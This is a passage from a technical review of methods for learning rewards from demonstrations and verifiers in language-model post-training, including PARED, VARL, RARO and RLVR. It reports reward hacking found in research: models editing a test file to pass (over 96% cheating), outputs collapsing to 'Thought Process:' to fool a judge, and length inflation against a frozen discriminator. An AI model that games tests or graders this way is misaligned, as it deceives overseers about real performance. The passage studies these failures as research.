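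None of these methods uses the survey's reward, log D − log(1 − D). PARED uses log D, VARL uses D, and RARO rewards the model for fooling a critic. Damani and colleagues chose D because VARL multiplies the discriminator's reward by 1 if the response passes the check and by 0 if it fails. The average of log D − log(1 − D) is minus a KL divergence, so it is never positive, and a model could raise its total reward by failing more often. D is always between 0 and 1, so a correct answer always earns a positive reward. In the example with answers A and B, that reward would be 0.75 and 0.33 at first and 0.5 for both after matching.

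All three methods also deal with shortcuts. When Damani and colleagues gave their discriminator full stories, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the model's stories swung up and down during training. They switched to giving the discriminator another language model's short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone. PARED's features are helpfulness and harmlessness scores, length, and the proportions of several topics.

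Even with these features, recognizing demonstrations is easier than recognizing quality. PARED's discriminators scored a randomly chosen demonstration above a randomly chosen model response 83% of the time for adult users and 91% for children. But when they picked the best of 16 responses from one model, a judge preferred their choice to a random alternative only 58.2% of the time, excluding ties. Wiliński and colleagues suggest that the 16 responses were too similar for selection to help much.

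RARO's critic compares the model's answer with the expert's answer to the same question. It writes out its reasoning, then either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. In the mathematics experiments, the critic gets a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0.55 for a tie, so when it can't tell the answers apart, it gets a slightly higher reward on average by declaring a tie than by guessing. The model gets 1 if the critic picks the model's answer as the expert's and 0.6 for a tie.

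This design improved accuracy on DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems. A model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 41.3% with the full method. With a critic that judged one answer at a time, as in the survey's derivation, it reached 36.9%, barely above SFT's 35.7%.

### When the reward stops moving

PARED gives the clearest evidence of what happens when the discriminator stays fixed. The demonstrations averaged 532 tokens, and the first discriminator learned to favor longer responses. When Wiliński and colleagues froze it and trained an SFT model against it, the model's average response length rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens, and the discriminator rated its responses above the demonstrations more than 90% of the time. But the trained model beat the original SFT model in only 58.1% of comparisons. When they retrained the discriminator regularly, length stayed near 648 tokens and the win rate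 was 85.8%. Removing length from the discriminator's features made the two approaches' win rates almost equal, at 83.7% and 84.6%.

A reward that changes during training can also correct cheating. In one VARL experiment, the model has to solve an arithmetic puzzle and return a test file unchanged, but it can pass by editing the test. A tenth of the demonstrations cheated this way. After SFT, RL on the test result alone led to cheating in more than 96% of cases, even with a KL penalty. With VARL the rate was 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. This is probably because the discriminator gives low scores to behavior that is more common in the model's responses than in the demonstrations. If 90% of the model's passing responses cheat but only 10% of the demonstrations do, the ideal D is 0.1 for cheating and 0.9 for honest solutions. Damani and colleagues caution that this depends on having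 mostly good demonstrations.

Another approach defines the reward relative to a fixed reference model. Zeng and colleagues describe choosing r to maximize the probability of the demonstrations under the policy π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x). This again minimizes the forward KL, but by fitting a reward. For the demonstrator with frequencies of 60% and 40%, a reference with 20% and 80%, and β = 1, the rewards are again 1.10 and −0.69, up to a shared constant. Because the reference is fixed, they don't vanish when the model matches the demonstrator. RARO's derivation starts from the same objective, but its critic trains against the current model's answers, so its reward changes as the model does.

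Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment*, use this approach for safety. They fit a separate reward for each of seven categories of harmful request, then keep these rewards fixed during RL. The "dynamic" part is a weight on each prompt that depends partly on how different the model's response is from the demonstration. The paper is inconsistent about whether a large weight marks an easy or a hard prompt. The formula gives more weight to prompts with less similar responses, but for similarities between 0 and 1, this part of the weight varies by a factor of at most about 1.5 within a category. Cheng and colleagues report better safety than every baseline with no loss of usefulness.

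### Improvement over SFT

In PARED's main experiment, Wiliński and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 4,000 demonstrations and compared each trained version with the original model, using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. SFT won 79.0% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Adding DPO raised this to 82.0%, and adding PARED instead raised it to 85.8%. The confidence intervals for DPO and PARED overlap slightly.

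PARED without SFT reached only 72.1%, but this shortfall is specific to the setup. It reached 84.6% without the length feature, and it beat SFT 64.6% to 57.9% with 500 demonstrations and 71.7% to 56.1% on another dataset.

It is less clear that PARED's results come from the demonstrations. Two of its features are quality scores from Gemma 3 27B, a much larger model. Starting from the original Qwen model, RL on the average of those two scores did as well as PARED, at 72.4%. After SFT, PARED did clearly better than the scores alone, at 85.8% to 73.8%. When the model being trained was Gemma 3 4B, the scores alone did better, at 75.9% to PARED's 61.8%.

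RARO has a stronger theoretical case against SFT. A demonstration often contains an answer without the reasoning behind it. To train a reasoning model on such answers by SFT, a developer would have to sum the answer's probability over every possible chain of reasoning, and there are far too many chains to do this. An adversarial reward scores only the answer, and the model learns the reasoning through RL.

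A 7-billion-parameter model trained with RARO scored 57.5% on DeepMath, compared with 42.3% for SFT and 66.2% for RL with a verifiable reward. SFT did slightly worse than the untrained model, which scored 44.2%. But each DeepMath demonstration is only the known correct answer, so a critic that checks whether two answers agree is close to a verifier. RARO also needed more training steps than RL with a verifiable reward, and each step took 15% to 32% longer.

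### Who wrote the demonstrations

The demonstrations in the PARED paper came from GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, despite the paper's title. GPT-5 wrote RARO's demonstrations for an arithmetic game, and o4-mini wrote those for VARL's test of cheating. Cheng and colleagues had the model being trained write its own safe responses. When a stronger model is the demonstrator, these methods are a form of distillation, in which a small model learns to resemble a large one. Success in that case is weak evidence that a reward can capture what people want.

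Three experiments used human work. Cai and colleagues trained models on about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation. GPT-5 wrote the prompts and judged the results, choosing the 7-billion-parameter RARO model's poem over the human one 25.0% of the time, compared with 5.9% for SFT. Training was less stable than in mathematics, and rewards rose and fell repeatedly.

Damani and colleagues used stories from Reddit and replaced a true correctness check with another model's judgment of whether a story was better than the human one. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. RL on the judgment alone did slightly better, but more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of the human ones.

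Their other human dataset had 22,000 programmers' corrections to faulty code. VARL raised the share of programs that passed all tests from 50% to 65%, with edits about as small as the programmers' own. RL on the tests alone reached about the same accuracy, but the model tended to rewrite whole programs. Training with the discriminator alone kept the edits small but did not improve accuracy. Damani and colleagues point out that you can see the size of an edit in every demonstration, but not why the edit works.

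## Is a learned reward needed, and is this inverse reinforcement learning?

A learned reward is another model to train, and the language model can exploit its errors. Sun and van der Schaar accept these drawbacks for three reasons: judging an answer is easier than writing one, a reward model can select answers while a language model is in use, and RL can find reasoning that no example contains. By contrast, they say, SFT on worked solutions often helps only with the types of question in the examples.

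Judging responses is easy, which is a good reason to collect comparisons, but DPO can use comparisons without a separate reward model. The argument about reasoning relies on DeepSeek-R1, which learned largely from automatic checks of its answers, so it supports using a reward but doesn't show that the reward must be learned. The strongest case for a learned reward is selecting among responses while the model is in use, because users' questions don't come with an answer key. Even there, Sun and van der Schaar go too far when they write that only reward models make this kind of optimization possible, since they elsewhere list self-consistency, which samples several solutions and keeps the most common final answer without a reward model.

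### Why a reward model can help

A language model can be trained directly on comparisons, yet fitting a reward model first often works better. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is surprising using the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data can lose information about its source but can't add any. A reward model therefore contains no more information about people's preferences than the comparisons used to train it. The responses that the language model writes during RL add no such information either, because they are scored by the reward model rather than by people.

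They also prove that fitting a reward and running RL on it can give the same policy as fitting the policy directly to the comparisons. This holds when the reward model can represent exactly the rewards that the available policies imply and training always finds the best fit. The first condition is fairly realistic, since developers usually build the reward model from the same network as the policy and change only the final layer.

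In experiments, however, Swamy and colleagues found that online training did better than offline training. They trained Pythia models, which are open language models, to summarize Reddit posts. The offline version ran DPO on human comparisons. The online version sampled 25 summaries per post, ranked them with a reward model trained on the same comparisons, and ran DPO on the best and worst of each 25. Both started from the same SFT model and took the same number of training steps. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher. A round of online training even improved a model already trained with DPO, with no new human data.

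Nearly tripling the number of training examples with new prompts barely changed the win rate. This is evidence against the idea that online training helps because extra samples make the search for a good policy easier, even though they add no information. Online training also helped when all the comparisons came from a single model's summaries, which counts against the explanation that reward models make better use of varied data.

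Swamy and colleagues found that separate reward models predicted held-out comparisons better than the rewards implied by policies. Zeng and colleagues report a similar difference on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model ranks pairs correctly. A separate reward model averaged 71.2%, and the reward implied by DPO averaged 51.2%.

Swamy and colleagues favor the explanation that verifying can be easier to learn than generating. In a maze, a reward model only has to learn that good paths reach the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to learn which way to turn at every square. If a simple reward explains the comparisons, reward-model training tends to find it, and RL then searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas DPO searches among all policies. Every policy has an implied reward, but getting from a reward to a policy is harder, because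 the right next token depends on everything that could follow it.

This predicts that the advantage should disappear when generating is as easy as verifying. With two-word summaries, which require almost no planning, online training raised the win rate by only about a point. Swamy and colleagues also replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written one. A reward model for ROUGE-L would have to store the human summaries, and a policy that had stored them could copy them. Online training didn't help at all in this case, although another pass of ordinary DPO helped slightly, so there was still room for improvement.

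The ROUGE-L result also has a simpler explanation. The reward model had no access to the human summaries, so its rankings may have been poor. The experiments also cover only summarization. Swamy and colleagues expect the advantage to vanish with unlimited data, although it did not shrink over the range they tested. Their case is therefore that a reward model makes better use of limited data, not that post-training requires one.

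Experiments on learning from demonstrations provide similar evidence. Zeng and colleagues started from an SFT version of Mistral 7B that scored 5.37 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation. Two rounds of learning a reward from demonstrations and training the model to maximize it raised the score to 6.60. SPIN, which trains a model to favor demonstrations over its own responses without a separate reward model, reached 6.16 after one round but fell to 3.29 after two.

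### Rewards that a program can check

The claim that post-training needs a learned reward is hard to defend for mathematics and programming. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program compares the model's final answer with a reference answer, or runs its code against tests, and typically gives a reward of 1 or 0.

Sun and van der Schaar first write that even mathematics has no oracle, so developers must generate the reward "in a data-driven manner." They later write that RLVR works "without the need for neural reward models." These statements are compatible only if "data-driven" doesn't mean "learned." An RLVR checker needs data in the form of problems with known answers, but nobody fits it to human behavior or judgments. Its designer writes a rule for success, much as one would for chess. The survey's abstract stresses the necessity of building neural reward models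 from human data, but tasks with such a checker don't require them.

Sun and van der Schaar are right that a checker is not an oracle. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of checkers' mistakes, such as treating "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. In one audit, four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. If a checker wrongly accepts a fraction ρ⁺ of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects a fraction ρ⁻ of correct ones, random errors shrink the learning signal by a factor of

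J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no incorrect ones, so J is about 0.90. A language-model checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of incorrect ones, so J is about 0.50.

The formula understates the risk of using a model, because the model's errors are often not random and the policy can learn to trigger them. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the judge tended to accept responses with generic openings, and after training 94% of the policy's outputs were just "Thought Process:". A learned reward can therefore be a poor substitute for a reliable rule where one exists, but most requests to a chatbot have no such rule.

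### One signal for a whole answer

A checker gives one number for an answer that may be thousands of tokens long. The credit assignment problem is working out which tokens contributed to that score. PPO handles it by training a second network to predict the final reward from a partial answer, so that a token gets credit when it leads to a better outcome than the network predicted.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, does without this network. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and gives answer i the advantage

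Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If two answers out of eight are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73, and each incorrect one gets −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, including those in a false step the model later corrected. GRPO relies on averaging over many samples. Useful steps should appear more often in correct answers. If all eight answers are correct, or all are incorrect, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

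Sun and van der Schaar describe a method by Chan and colleagues (2024) that divides the reward among tokens according to attention scores, the weights a language model places on different tokens. They report that this makes PPO more stable and efficient. But a token with a high attention score isn't necessarily one that made the answer correct. The final reward can't be used to check this, because rewards of 0, 0 and 1 for the three steps of a solution add up to the same total as a third for each step.

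Process reward models learn to grade individual steps, which gives more information, but they bring back the problems of a learned reward. Gupta and Joshi cite a model trained with GRPO against a process reward model. When researchers rephrased the trained model's answers, 43% of the gain in reward vanished, which shows that much of the gain had come from wording instead of logic.

### Does RLVR mostly teach format?

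Sun and van der Schaar suggest that RLVR improves mathematics scores less by teaching new reasoning than by teaching effective formats, such as long chains of reasoning or solutions written as programs. On this view, RLVR builds a good prompt into the model. Their main evidence is *Spurious Rewards* (2025) by Rulin Shao and colleagues, in which rewards that did not track correctness still raised scores. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) uses three such rewards. One is a coin flip, one rewards only incorrect answers, and one rewards answers that match a wrong answer the model often gives.

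It is surprising that a coin-flip reward could help, because every answer is equally likely to get a positive or negative advantage, so the updates should cancel out on average. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) examines the role of clipping, a rule in PPO and GRPO that limits how much a change in a token's probability can count in one update. Clipping can leave a net effect, mainly by changing how concentrated the model's output is. Greater concentration could raise the score of a model whose most likely answers are already mostly right.

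Memorization is another explanation. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports training three models with incorrect rewards and testing them on six benchmarks. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B improved substantially, but Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 7B did not. The paper also measured how well models could complete a problem when given only part of it. Training made Qwen models better at this, though less clearly for Qwen3-8B than for the older Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but it did not help the Llama or OLMo models. This suggests that Qwen had seen benchmark problems in pre-training and that the spurious rewards made it more likely to recall them.

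Neither account is complete. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes two versions of OLMo 2 that trained on the same responses with the same random rewards but ended up with different results. The difference must therefore depend on the model being trained, not on which responses happened to be rewarded.

Accurate rewards also matter more than the spurious-reward results suggest. In experiments by Lv and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B went from 4.8% to 75.9% on MATH-500 with correct rewards. It still reached 72.0% with flipped rewards on 40% of the questions, but learned nothing with half flipped, where J reaches zero. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with 30% flipped.

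Format probably accounts for some of these gains. A starting score of 4.8% is so low that many answers may have been in a form the checker couldn't parse, and Gupta and Joshi note that the method of extracting answers can change MATH scores by up to 10 points. But the survey's broader claim doesn't hold across model families, and gains from incorrect rewards don't show that format was the cause.

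### Three meanings of inverse reinforcement learning

IRL in the narrow sense, associated with Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), recovers the objective a demonstrator is pursuing. Pieter Abbeel and Ng (2004) used IRL for apprenticeship learning, where the reward is mainly a means of performing as well as the demonstrator. Sun and van der Schaar cite neither paper and connect their work to the field through imitation methods such as GAIL and AIRL. They define IRL as learning a reward from behavior such that maximizing the reward reproduces the behavior, but in practice they also apply the term to almost any reward learned from data.

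Because of this omission, the survey lacks a good argument for learning a reward, namely that a reward can be simpler than the policy it produces. Swamy and colleagues trace this idea to Ng and Russell, and it is a better reason than some that the survey gives.

| Method | Recovers a demonstrator's objective? | Learns a reward that reproduces recorded behavior? | Learns any reward from data? |
|---|---|---|---|
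| SFT | No | No, it copies the behavior directly | No |
| Reward model from comparisons | Yes, if the annotator is the demonstrator | Yes for annotators' choices, no for the responses | Yes |
| DPO | As above, but implicitly | As above, but implicitly | Yes, implicitly |
| Prompt-OIRL | No | No | Yes |
| Verifiable rewards | No | No | No |

Comparisons are the most disputed case. Zeng and colleagues argue that reward learning in RLHF is a special case of IRL, because a demonstration is a choice from all possible responses and a comparison is a choice from only two. This holds if the behavior being modeled is the annotator's choice, but not if it is the writing of the responses, since RLHF is meant to produce better responses than those in the dataset. The survey is inconsistent on this point. Its table of problem settings lists RLHF and DPO under preference-based RL, separate from IRL, but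 the text later describes both as IRL methods.

Zeng and colleagues also treat SFT as a special case of IRL. Any policy π is optimal for the reward β log(π/π_ref) under the usual KL penalty, so one can always assign a reward to a policy after training it. But by that standard every way of training a language model is IRL, so the label no longer distinguishes one method from another.

The label "inverse reinforcement learning" fits worst for Prompt-OIRL, which Sun, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2023) introduced in *Query-Dependent Prompt Evaluation and Optimization with Offline Inverse RL*. The method chooses an instruction, such as "Let's think step by step", to accompany each arithmetic question. Researchers who have tested such instructions have records of which ones led to correct answers. Prompt-OIRL trains a classifier on these records to predict whether an instruction will work for a new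 question, then picks the one most likely to work without calling the language model.

The classifier is useful. When the records covered only one instruction, Prompt-OIRL did 24.3% better than always using that instruction. When they covered several, it did 8.8% better than using the single best instruction for every question. Choosing among 110 instructions for GPT-3.5 cost about $0.0006 per question, compared with $0.10 for having the model check its own answers. The classifier was weaker on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, where its accuracy and precision for GPT-3.5 were both about 66%, close to what it would have scored by predicting success every time.

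The records already contain the reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. They include failures as well as successes, and they show no expert behavior for the method to explain. Sun and colleagues call the records demonstrations, but the method is ordinary supervised prediction of a known outcome. The method still supports the case for reward models when a language model is in use, because the classifier can make predictions about questions whose answers nobody has checked.

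### How much the data can determine

Sun and van der Schaar note that reward models in IRL "are not unique." If we assume only that demonstrators choose a response with the highest reward, then a constant reward explains any behavior, because it makes every response equally good. Even if we rule out constant rewards, when a person always gives answer A, we can infer that A is at least as good as B and C, but not whether B is better than C.

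The model behind RLHF assumes that better responses are more likely but not certain. The demonstrator's probabilities π then determine the reward as β log(π/π_ref), the expression behind DPO, plus an arbitrary number for each prompt. Comparisons don't determine that number either. Under this assumption, a constant reward explains only the reference policy's behavior. Zeng and colleagues note that the best-fitting reward becomes unique if the score of one reference response is known. For instance, a developer could give a plain refusal a score of 0 for every prompt, so that a positive score would mean "better than refusing."

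The arbitrary number affects neither best-of-N sampling nor the policy RL finds. GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's mean. It matters when a developer compares scores across prompts, for example to decide which of a chatbot's answers a person should review. Checkers and Prompt-OIRL avoid the problem because their labels have an absolute meaning.

A wrong assumption about the demonstrator can do more harm. Suppose someone gives answer A 60% of the time and B 40%. If we assume that without any preference they would give each answer half the time, then with β = 1 the reward for A is higher than for B by log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. But if habit alone would have led them to give A 80% of the time, the difference is 0.41 − log(0.8/0.2) ≈ −0.98, so they actually prefer B.

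More demonstrations can't reveal the mistake, because both explanations predict the same 60–40 split. An error in β is less serious because it changes the size of the difference but not its sign. SFT would reproduce the split whichever explanation is true, but RL on the wrong reward could push the model toward A, the worse answer.
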